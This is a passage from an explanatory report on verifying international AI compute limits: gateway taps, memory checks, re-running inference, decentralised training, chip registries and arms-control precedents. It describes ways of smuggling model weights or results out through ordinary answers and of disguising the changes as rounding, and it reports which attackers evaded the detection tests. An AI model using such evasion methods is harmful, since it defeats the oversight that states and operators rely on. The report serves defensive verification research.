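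Such a gateway is meant to stop the finished model from leaving undetected, but it would not stop a hidden training run, and some information could still escape inside ordinary answers to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at up to 40 megabits a second for a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, even if the verifier re-runs the inference. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to send out the 250-billion-weight model in about 23 days. The researchers have simulated parts of the gateway in software but have not built it, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They have left taps between chips to later work.

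### Asking the memory

Baker and colleagues suggest that if taps could also send data into a cluster, the verifier could check what the cluster's memory holds by uploading enough random data to nearly fill it, then requesting the data back. A chip that can return the data has had little room to store anything else. At 100 GB/s, filling the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s would take 6.4 seconds, and reading the data back would take another 6.4 seconds.

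So far this exists for a single chip. Monfared and colleagues ran a memory test on an H100 that works on the same principle, with requests arriving at random intervals of up to two minutes. The test barely increased the chip's power draw, and it could still distinguish data in the chip's own memory from data held elsewhere when the request came over a network.

For a whole cluster, the data would have to fill almost all of the memory, because a hidden run could spread over whatever space was left. In the example's cluster of 10,000 H100s, 1% of the memory is 8 terabytes, enough to hold the weights, gradients and running averages of a model with 500 billion weights.

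Like the single-chip test, this one suits chips that the operator has declared idle. In the example, inspectors could use it to check the 0.7 million idle chip-hours, for which the power meters are otherwise the only evidence. Baker and colleagues mention a variant for clusters that serve users, in which the verifier asks for the weights of a particular model. The chips need the declared model's weights in memory anyway, so this check would take up much less of the operator's memory, but it would leave the rest of the memory unchecked.

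## Can unauthorised inference be detected as well as training?

An agreement that limited only training would let a state run any model it already had, on as many chips as it liked. States might want rules about inference too. Baker and colleagues suggest a ban on deploying a model at scale until tests show that its risks are manageable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the example of a rule against deploying undeclared models.

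### What a state could do with large-scale inference

A state could hardly hide that it was serving a restricted model to millions of people. Deployments without public users are easier to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a rival's public products would miss disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research, and that a dishonest operator might recognise the tests and behave well during them.

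Such a deployment could run 200,000 AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves) day and night on 5,000 chips of the H100's generation. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, close to the rate reported for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's service. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 40 of them. The agents could do research or look for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

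The same 5,000 chips could also generate training data for a new model. At full speed, they would produce 17 trillion tokens in about 20 days, as many as the 10^26 FLOP training run in the first section uses.

### Why permitted and forbidden inference look alike

Kimpson and colleagues' power meter can detect training hidden in declared inference because chips pause together during training. Forbidden inference hidden among permitted inference has no such pattern to distinguish it. Both kinds of inference consist of prefill and decode, and two models of the same design and size do the same calculations on different numbers. Kimpson's check against declared work would therefore probably accept either model.

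A verifier therefore has to find out which model ran, who it ran for, and how much it ran. Compute accounting addresses the last question, but the other two require records of the model's inputs and outputs.

### A gateway that fingerprints the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would collect those records at the data centre's connections to the outside world.

1. **Close other routes.** Guards and inspections ensure that every cable leaving the site passes through the gateway. MIRI's paper on side channels stresses that such taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication.
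2. **Clean the packets.** Data travel in packets, and each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill freely. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the headers nor the timing can carry a message.
3. **Hash the contents.** The gateway sends the verifier a hash of each group of packets. The operator keeps the originals.
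4. **Challenge.** The verifier later picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator delivers the original prompts and answers to a secured cluster, which runs the model again and checks that the output gives the same hash.

As with chip records, a few thousand random challenges would probably expose an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Whoever chose the random numbers for the headers could use them to send messages, so each side supplies a device that commits to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway combines the two numbers by writing a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 from the operator and 0110 from the verifier give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because neither knew the other's number when it committed.

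The verifier can use a passive splitter, which contains no electronics, to check that the headers carry the agreed numbers, much as the operator checks the hashes. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique for verifying a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, but the gateway makes that assurance less important.

The operator might still worry that the verifier could guess its customers' conversations from the hashes. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month. Hashing 100 packets together would remove the problem.

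The drives to store a year of original data from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. With about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, the chips would send out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. An operator that kept only the tokens, at four bytes each, would need about 25 petabytes. The taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, according to Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

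Customers' objections may be a bigger obstacle to storing conversations than the cost. Some AI companies offer to retain none of a customer's data, which conflicts with keeping a year of conversations for inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days if nothing looks wrong, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small customers. The last option would make the check less precise, because a small customer might not notice if a model somewhat smaller than the declared one had answered.

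The gateway does not stop undeclared work inside the building, and an operator can still hide information in ordinary answers. Re-running the model can expose much of that information.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one using a random number, which it derives from a starting value called the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a re-run should give the same answer.

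In practice, a re-run gives nearly the same answer, but rounding can change some words. Suppose the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.600 and "lay" 0.300, and the software picks "sat" whenever the random number is below 0.600. A random number of 0.5995 gives "sat". If rounding makes the re-run calculate 0.599 instead, the same random number gives "lay". These rounding differences most commonly occur because a server handles varying numbers of requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

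*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that rounding could change the choice at only about 2% of tokens. The verifier should feed the recorded prompt and answer through the model in a single pass and check, at each position, which token the seed would have picked after the recorded text. It should not generate a new answer to compare with the recorded one, because one changed token alters all the text after it. The single pass works like prefill and uses the chips three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer did.

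For each token, the method estimates how likely honest rounding was to produce it and checks whether it was among the model's few most likely tokens. It labels tokens that fail both tests "dangerous".

Rinberg and colleagues tested a check meant to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. They used four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, 500 real user prompts, and answers of up to 500 tokens. Someone free to choose every token could hide about 17 bits in each. On the largest model, the check cut this to less than 0.5% of that, or about 0.1 bit per token. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

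The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its main text. Even if the rate were 0.01% of tokens, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm.

A companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), is closer to what a treaty needs. Its version of the check could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens of output, whether a provider had served a model with weights compressed to four bits. If the provider also supplied small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one, though a lightly fine-tuned copy might be harder.

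Operators could also remove most of the variation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced inference bit for bit without slowing the original service. The verifier needs details such as which requests the server handled together, but it doesn't need the same chip, because software can imitate the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer, which could help expose an operator that ran its declared work somewhere else.

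*LLM-42* (2026) changes the service instead. The server generates tokens at normal speed, recalculates them in a fixed order before releasing them, and backtracks if the results differ. Either approach would make it much harder for an operator to pass off deliberate changes as rounding errors.

### A test that inspectors can read after every answer

If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a verifier that keeps using it will eventually raise a false alarm, with a 92% chance of doing so within 250 honest answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test whose result inspectors can check after every answer, for as long as they like, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

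In honest runs of four models, between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed from the re-run, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so a difference alone is weak evidence. But honest differences mostly occur where two tokens were nearly tied for selection, so a difference where one token was well ahead is more suspicious.

Like Kimpson and colleagues' power test, this one keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the total by

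1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't. q is the rate at which honest answers contain such a difference, estimated on the high side, and λ is a weight that the program sets from earlier answers. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 4. A suspicious answer multiplies the total by 4.6, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow. If hidden messages made half of all answers suspicious, the total would typically pass 200 after about ten answers.

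The alarm goes off if the total reaches 200, which has at most a 0.5% chance of ever happening with an honest server. The other 0.5% allows for the possibility that q was too low. The full test averages seven such totals, each with its own definition of "well ahead".

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on attackers who knew the seed and attackers who didn't. Knowing the seed let an attacker make its changes look more like honest rounding.

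| Model | Honest answers with a difference | Attacker without the seed: answers before alarm (median) | Attacker with the seed, highest leak rate tested: caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every trial and raised no false alarms. The attacker who had the seed usually evaded detection on the last two models, which are mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network. Even without cheating, those two models produced more of the differences that the test treats as suspicious, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but the result is worrying because DeepSeek's V4, a frontier model, has the same design.

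Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned Rinberg and colleagues' classifier into an alarm that went off at the first token classified as dangerous. It went off on nearly every honest stream of answers and never caught the attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results from many tokens, so this tests one possible rule.

### From stolen weights to a treaty

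Both studies assume that the company is honest and an intruder has taken over its server, but under a treaty the operator itself is the suspect. Rinberg and colleagues rely on honest logs, a trusted computer for the re-runs, and a random selection that the attacker can't predict. The gateway's hashes could replace the logs, the secured cluster could do the re-runs, and the verifier could make the random selection.

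The seed is harder to deal with because an operator that runs the software knows it. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the better guide to performance between states. A separate device that picks the tokens could keep the seed from the rest of the server, but it would complicate the service. The verifier also has to measure the honest rate of differences while it knows that the server is working as it should, and perhaps again whenever the software or the mix of prompts changes. Kimpson's monitor has a similar problem with reference recordings.

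Identifying the model is the most useful thing to carry over. If re-running the declared model with the declared prompt and seed reproduces an answer, a restricted model very probably did not write it. But every re-run will also match if an operator uses an approved model for a forbidden cyberattack and records it honestly. To detect that, a program in the secured cluster would have to read the conversation and judge its purpose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI design, includes rules on permitted uses as well as approved models, but judging the purpose of a conversation is much harder than comparing tokens.

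The limit on leaks is less effective against unauthorised inference than against theft of model weights. A thief has to move a terabyte of weights, so a limit of 0.1 bit per token is a serious obstacle, but the results of forbidden inference may be only a few pages of text. At the leak rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for a cluster of 200,000 chips, a 10,000-token report would get out in less than five milliseconds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that their test does not protect small secrets. Cankaya and colleagues say the main remaining risk is hidden computing whose results leak out in small amounts, and that countering it requires separate checks on how the chips are used.

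### When the results never leave the building

Some inference is useful even if its results never leave the site. A state could run agents there to improve its next model or generate training data for it. The gateway would then have no outgoing results to record.

Compute accounting is the most direct check, because hidden inference uses chip-hours that the declared work does not explain. But a gap too small for a large training run can still hide a lot of inference. In the 10,000-chip example, the unexplained 13% of capacity was too little for a training run at the European threshold, yet it equals about 1,300 chips working all month, enough for 52,000 agents at the rates above. An agreement that covered inference would therefore need tighter accounting, but utilisation varies most in inference, depending on how the operator serves its users. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might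 declare inference that took less computing than it appears to, so they would require a re-run to match the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

Taps inside the building could record the hidden work. According to Cankaya's study of network taps, these would be harder to install than taps on outside links and would need to be introduced gradually. They are also better suited to detecting training than inference, because a large training run has to send gradients between servers. Eight H100s can hold a model with about 300 billion 16-bit weights and run it with almost no traffic to other servers. To record inference, the taps would have to sit between the chips within each server, where data rates are highest. The MIRI design adds memory wiping, which would force an operator to reload an undeclared model after each wipe.

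If the hidden inference produced training data, the verifier has another chance to detect it when the operator trains on that data. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator show where a random sample of its training data came from and, for data written by a model, hand over the program that generated it. Inspectors could then check whether the operator had declared the matching inference. Hidden inference that ran agents to produce ideas or computer code would leave no such record.

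Employees might know about an unauthorised run even if no instrument recorded it. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, and that staff who allocate a cluster's chips may notice work that contradicts the declarations. They propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that nobody who reports a violation stands out. But running a finished model probably takes fewer people than training one, and a small, loyal team might keep the run secret.

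## Could a large run escape by being split up, made smaller or moved to unmonitored chips?

The checks described so far work best on a run that uses registered chips at a single site and exceeds the compute limit. An operator could try to escape them by spreading the run over many sites, using better algorithms to reduce the compute it needs, or running it on chips that no inspector has counted.

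### One run at many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange gradients at every step, so operators put them in one building. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others only the accumulated change, usually compressed. If the sites exchange once every hundred steps, average traffic falls by a factor of 100. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

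*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a developer that links its own clusters from a community that pools its members' computers. Large companies may link clusters simply because a single site doesn't have enough power. Google has introduced a network design that treats a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect data centres in different regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. Heavy traffic between two data centres is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

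The best-documented runs over the public internet come from communities and start-ups. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using up to 20 groups of chips at a time. The groups computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging data, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model a seventh of the size, the figure was 82%. Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, though differences in the data may explain part of that.

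Covenant-72B's training run used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a different approach, which divides the model among sites so that no site has to hold all of it. The company trained a model with 100 billion weights this way but stopped after about two days because of the cost, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total.

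Time spent computing overstates how well split-up training works, because it leaves out how much the model learns. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one copy of the model to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase lost another third of the remaining compute, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a central one. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports better results, with eight loosely linked groups of chips matching ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

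Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. It thinks larger decentralised runs are technically feasible but doubts that the networks behind them will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. This doubt is about networks of start-ups and volunteers that must recruit chip owners, which a state that already owns the chips would not need to do.

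*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated a well-funded developer that kept every site too small to require registration under the strictest published proposal. The developer could still exceed every compute threshold now in law. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about three times as much as it would have in one data centre. At 10^26 FLOP, the hardware cost billions of dollars and filled thousands of sites, and a well-planned centralised run could have produced an equally good model with about a fifth of the compute. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the underlying experiments, which used at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman proposes that states register clusters by their total memory as well as their speed, which would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by roughly half.

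### What a cloud provider could notice

If an operator rents its chips, the cloud company can also see the pieces of a split run. Banks already look for "structuring", in which a customer breaks a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the same idea to a training run that a developer has divided into consecutive jobs or spread over several accounts. The method has three steps.

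1. **Sort each job.** The provider compares the job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training.
2. **Add up the pieces.** For each customer, the provider combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
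3. **Inspect.** If the combined compute passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, the customer gets an inspection.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they know who their customers are, and that they share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator. A customer can add fake activity to a job, but this doesn't reduce the compute or bandwidth the training needs. Seferis and Fist identify one case where the method fails, which is when parallel jobs exchange almost no data. They consider this unlikely at the frontier because even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave large, regular exchanges.

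No experiment has tested this argument, and the lower threshold would flag many innocent customers. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for single jobs. About 390 H100s running at their rated speed would reach that in a month. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, enough for about 40,000 such jobs at once. Much of that work would be inference or simulation, so the provider would need a good classifier to separate it from training. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training from their host.

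Rahman is much more pessimistic about internet monitoring, and rates it as very unlikely to expose a split run by anyone. The two views are compatible because a cloud company knows which of its machines are busy and who is renting them, whereas an internet provider sees encrypted data among millions of other connections. However, no cloud company is monitoring an operator that uses its own chips.

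### Slowing the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips communicate with each other. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can serve a large model but can't exchange gradients efficiently with other groups. Working alone, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limit, but they wouldn't have to see any code.

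In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second on traffic between servers, using two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. A basic form of low-communication training cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it because it sent bursts of at least 150 megabytes a second.

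The margin is narrower for methods built for slow connections. Lidin and colleagues measured Covenant-72B's efficiency with each group limited to sending 110 megabits a second (14 times the proposed limit) and receiving 500 (63 times). A strict limit would probably still make training across sites more expensive. In Rahman's simulation, reducing each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 (slightly above the proposed limit) made a run of 10^25 FLOP about 90 times as expensive.

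Scher and Thiergart call bandwidth limits especially promising, but they expect advances in distributed training to make verification harder in general. They think groups of about 5,000 chips might be able to combine for a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A bandwidth limit inside registered sites would not affect unregistered ones. Rahman considers slowing everyone's internet connection instead, but rejects this as an extreme burden on the public.

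Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in their test. The monitor was software on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily have falsified its readings. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, both of which may need much less traffic. Loading a model onto a server also exceeds the limit, so honest operators would need an exception. The weights could be sent through a server that the verifier trusts, which could check them first. Reinforcement learning makes this exception risky because the chips that generate attempts repeatedly need new weights, so the verifier would have to restrict how often an operator could use the exception.

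### Limits that weaken every year

A developer can get under a compute limit without hiding anything if better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a model needs C FLOP today and the yearly gain is g, the same ability will need

C ÷ g^t

after t years. An agreement that restricted AI research might slow the gain, and Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5 in that case. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, and gives the number of H100s that could train it in 29 days.

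| Years from now | FLOP needed (gain of 3) | H100s | FLOP needed (gain of 1.5) | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 33,000 | 6.7×10^25 | 67,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 11,000 | 4.4×10^25 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 3,700 | 3.0×10^25 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^23 | 410 | 1.3×10^25 | 13,000 |

At the faster rate, with the compute needed falling threefold each year, the model could be trained after five years with no more compute than Covenant-72B used over the public internet. A law that still set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would then allow a model that takes 2.4×10^28 FLOP to train today. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, so the current rate may be different.

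A compute limit is weakened further if it does not count compute used after pretraining. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run and predicts that much of the compute would go to generating training data and attempts for reinforcement learning. Both tasks are easier to spread over many sites than pretraining. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralised reinforcement-learning run, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that trained the model. A rule that counted only the training machines would have missed 80% of the total. Developers can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer, which Rahman notes can have the same effect as a larger training run.

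The obvious response is to lower the thresholds regularly. Seferis and Fist say this would change only the numbers in their method, and MIRI expects states to keep adjusting which chips count as AI compute. The draft treaty on superintelligence would start much lower, banning pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. It also aims to stop progress in algorithms.

But lower thresholds are harder to verify. Baker and colleagues limited their scheme to runs that use thousands of chips for months, or roughly 1.6×10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than that in 20 months. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take four and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for runs on a thousand chips or fewer, which are hard to detect from satellite images or power records.

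### How few hidden chips are enough?

The number of chips a hidden run needs depends on how long the operator is willing to wait. A very long run makes little sense while the technology is improving quickly, because a rival could start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting, in years:

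T = 1 ÷ (g_chips + g_algorithms + g_budget)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. At recent rates, computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold each year, algorithms improve threefold, and spending on frontier training grows 3.5-fold. T is then 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes a strict agreement would lower these factors to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which makes T about two years. So an agreement that slowed AI progress would also make long runs on a small hidden cluster more worthwhile.

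| Size of run | H100s needed for one month | For 4.5 months | For two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 2,100 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 21,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 960,000 | 210,000 | 40,000 |

These figures assume one efficient cluster. If splitting tripled the compute needed, a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12,000 H100s.

Any estimate of who has which chips could be off by far more than even 12,000. If a world registry missed 1% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, the missing chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. For that run to take at least two years, the registry could miss no more than 0.025%. ChinaTalk's estimate for China alone ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Not all of those chips are hidden, but a state could leave a few thousand out of its declaration and its total would still look plausible to outsiders.

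Rahman points out that location checks and similar controls can't be added to many chips already in use, so those chips will remain a gap in monitoring for as long as they work. Google's team trained one model on two types of its own chips, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest, and matched the results of a run in which every group waited for the others. An operator could therefore combine unregistered older chips with registered new ones, and the registered share might look too small to break the rules.

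A hidden cluster needs upkeep. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 4,000 chips would have about two failures a day, or 1,400 over two years, and the operator would need technicians and probably spare parts. Tracking new chips from the factory would make replacements harder to get without attracting attention. Tracking would be less effective against a state with its own chip factories, unless that state let inspectors into them.

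### The difference between a company and a state

The most important gap for a company is that it can make the run smaller. Training a better model below the limit is legal and needs no concealment, and only a change in the rule can prevent it. Hiding a large run is harder, especially if the company has to split it, because it then needs more chips, whose purchase leaves invoices, and more sites, which need more staff. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against anyone but a state. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of export controls on AI chips. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training.

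For a state, unmonitored chips matter most. If the verifier had counted every chip, splitting a run would not help much, because the pieces would still use chip-hours that the operator had to explain. But a state with a few thousand uncounted chips could split them among sites too small for outsiders to detect. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states, since a foreign programme can hardly reach or protect the people involved, and rates registries and short-notice inspections as only medium.

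Finding one site might not stop such a run either. Google designed its method to keep training going when a group of chips fails, so the run would also continue if inspectors shut one group down. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across all suspected sites.

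## Would rival states accept the monitoring, and what would follow an alarm?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. Every visit also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, though the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

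States would have much the same argument about AI. None of the detectors described so far gives certain results, and most ways of making the results more certain give the verifier more access.

### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this problem. One state promises not to build a weapon, and another monitors it. The promise holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, that means

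[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one that gets caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

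If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5, monitoring has to catch unfinished work at least 28% of the time. If the weapon is so powerful that G is 80, that rises to 72%. AI might require an even higher detection rate, because in the model a state that cheats successfully reveals its weapon to gain bargaining power, while a state with a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly.

Inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as where the other side is weak. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if deterring cheating requires less access than that.

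According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and a security service that had hidden weapons programmes and also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

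Negotiators did better with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether each departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the remaining risk acceptable. This precedent favours monitoring AI with instruments that reveal only one narrow fact.

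### Why nuclear inspections were tolerable

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and by how many other activities depend on the same technology.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
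| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Inspectors have to enter an enrichment plant to learn what it is for, but they learn little there about the country's aircraft or army. This is why so many states could accept the visits.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" and conclude that attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems. Inspectors would need to examine the inner workings of an AI system to learn its purpose, and similar systems will be in use throughout the armed forces and the economy. They suggest that states agree on rules of behaviour instead, although states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

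This seems right for a ban on military uses of AI but too sweeping for a limit on large training runs, because an inspector can check how much a cluster has computed without asking what the result is for. Daley places large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects. Inspectors checking one declared run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

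### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

Even data that look harmless can reveal a lot. For example, Daley suggests that a rival might use a series of summary reports from a laboratory's chips to work out how often the laboratory runs experiments. Records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, such data could indicate when the next model is due. The AI tools that help a verifier find a forbidden run also make these inferences easier, and the verifier can keep the data until it has better tools. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already warned that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier.

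Daley expects a vicious circle. An operator that fears being spied on releases less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which gives the operator more to fear.

Opponents of a monitoring treaty will be able to point to real gaps. During the test-ban talks, opponents stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Similarly, some disguises have fooled detectors in tests on one chip, but nobody knows how well they would work on 100,000 chips, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could cite the same experiment.

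Daley proposes technical limits on what each monitoring channel can reveal, and a way for the operator to check what the verifier collected and kept. The secured cluster that releases only a pass or a fail is one such design. It would not stop a rival from combining those results with its own intelligence. Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

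### The case that layered monitoring could work

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because they rely on six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified.

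If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each of the six layers, and the layers were independent, it would escape all of them only once in 64 times. This is a strong argument for tolerating imperfect instruments. But some failures affect several layers at once. An undeclared cluster has no taps or sensors, and perhaps no chips with the required security features, so the only evidence would come from people. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope and describes them as more a political problem than a technical one.

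The instruments also need much more research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent the technical layers until that research is done. The hardware alone would take several years, by the estimates in earlier sections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that verification "may be workable" but notes that it is hard to prove that something has not happened.

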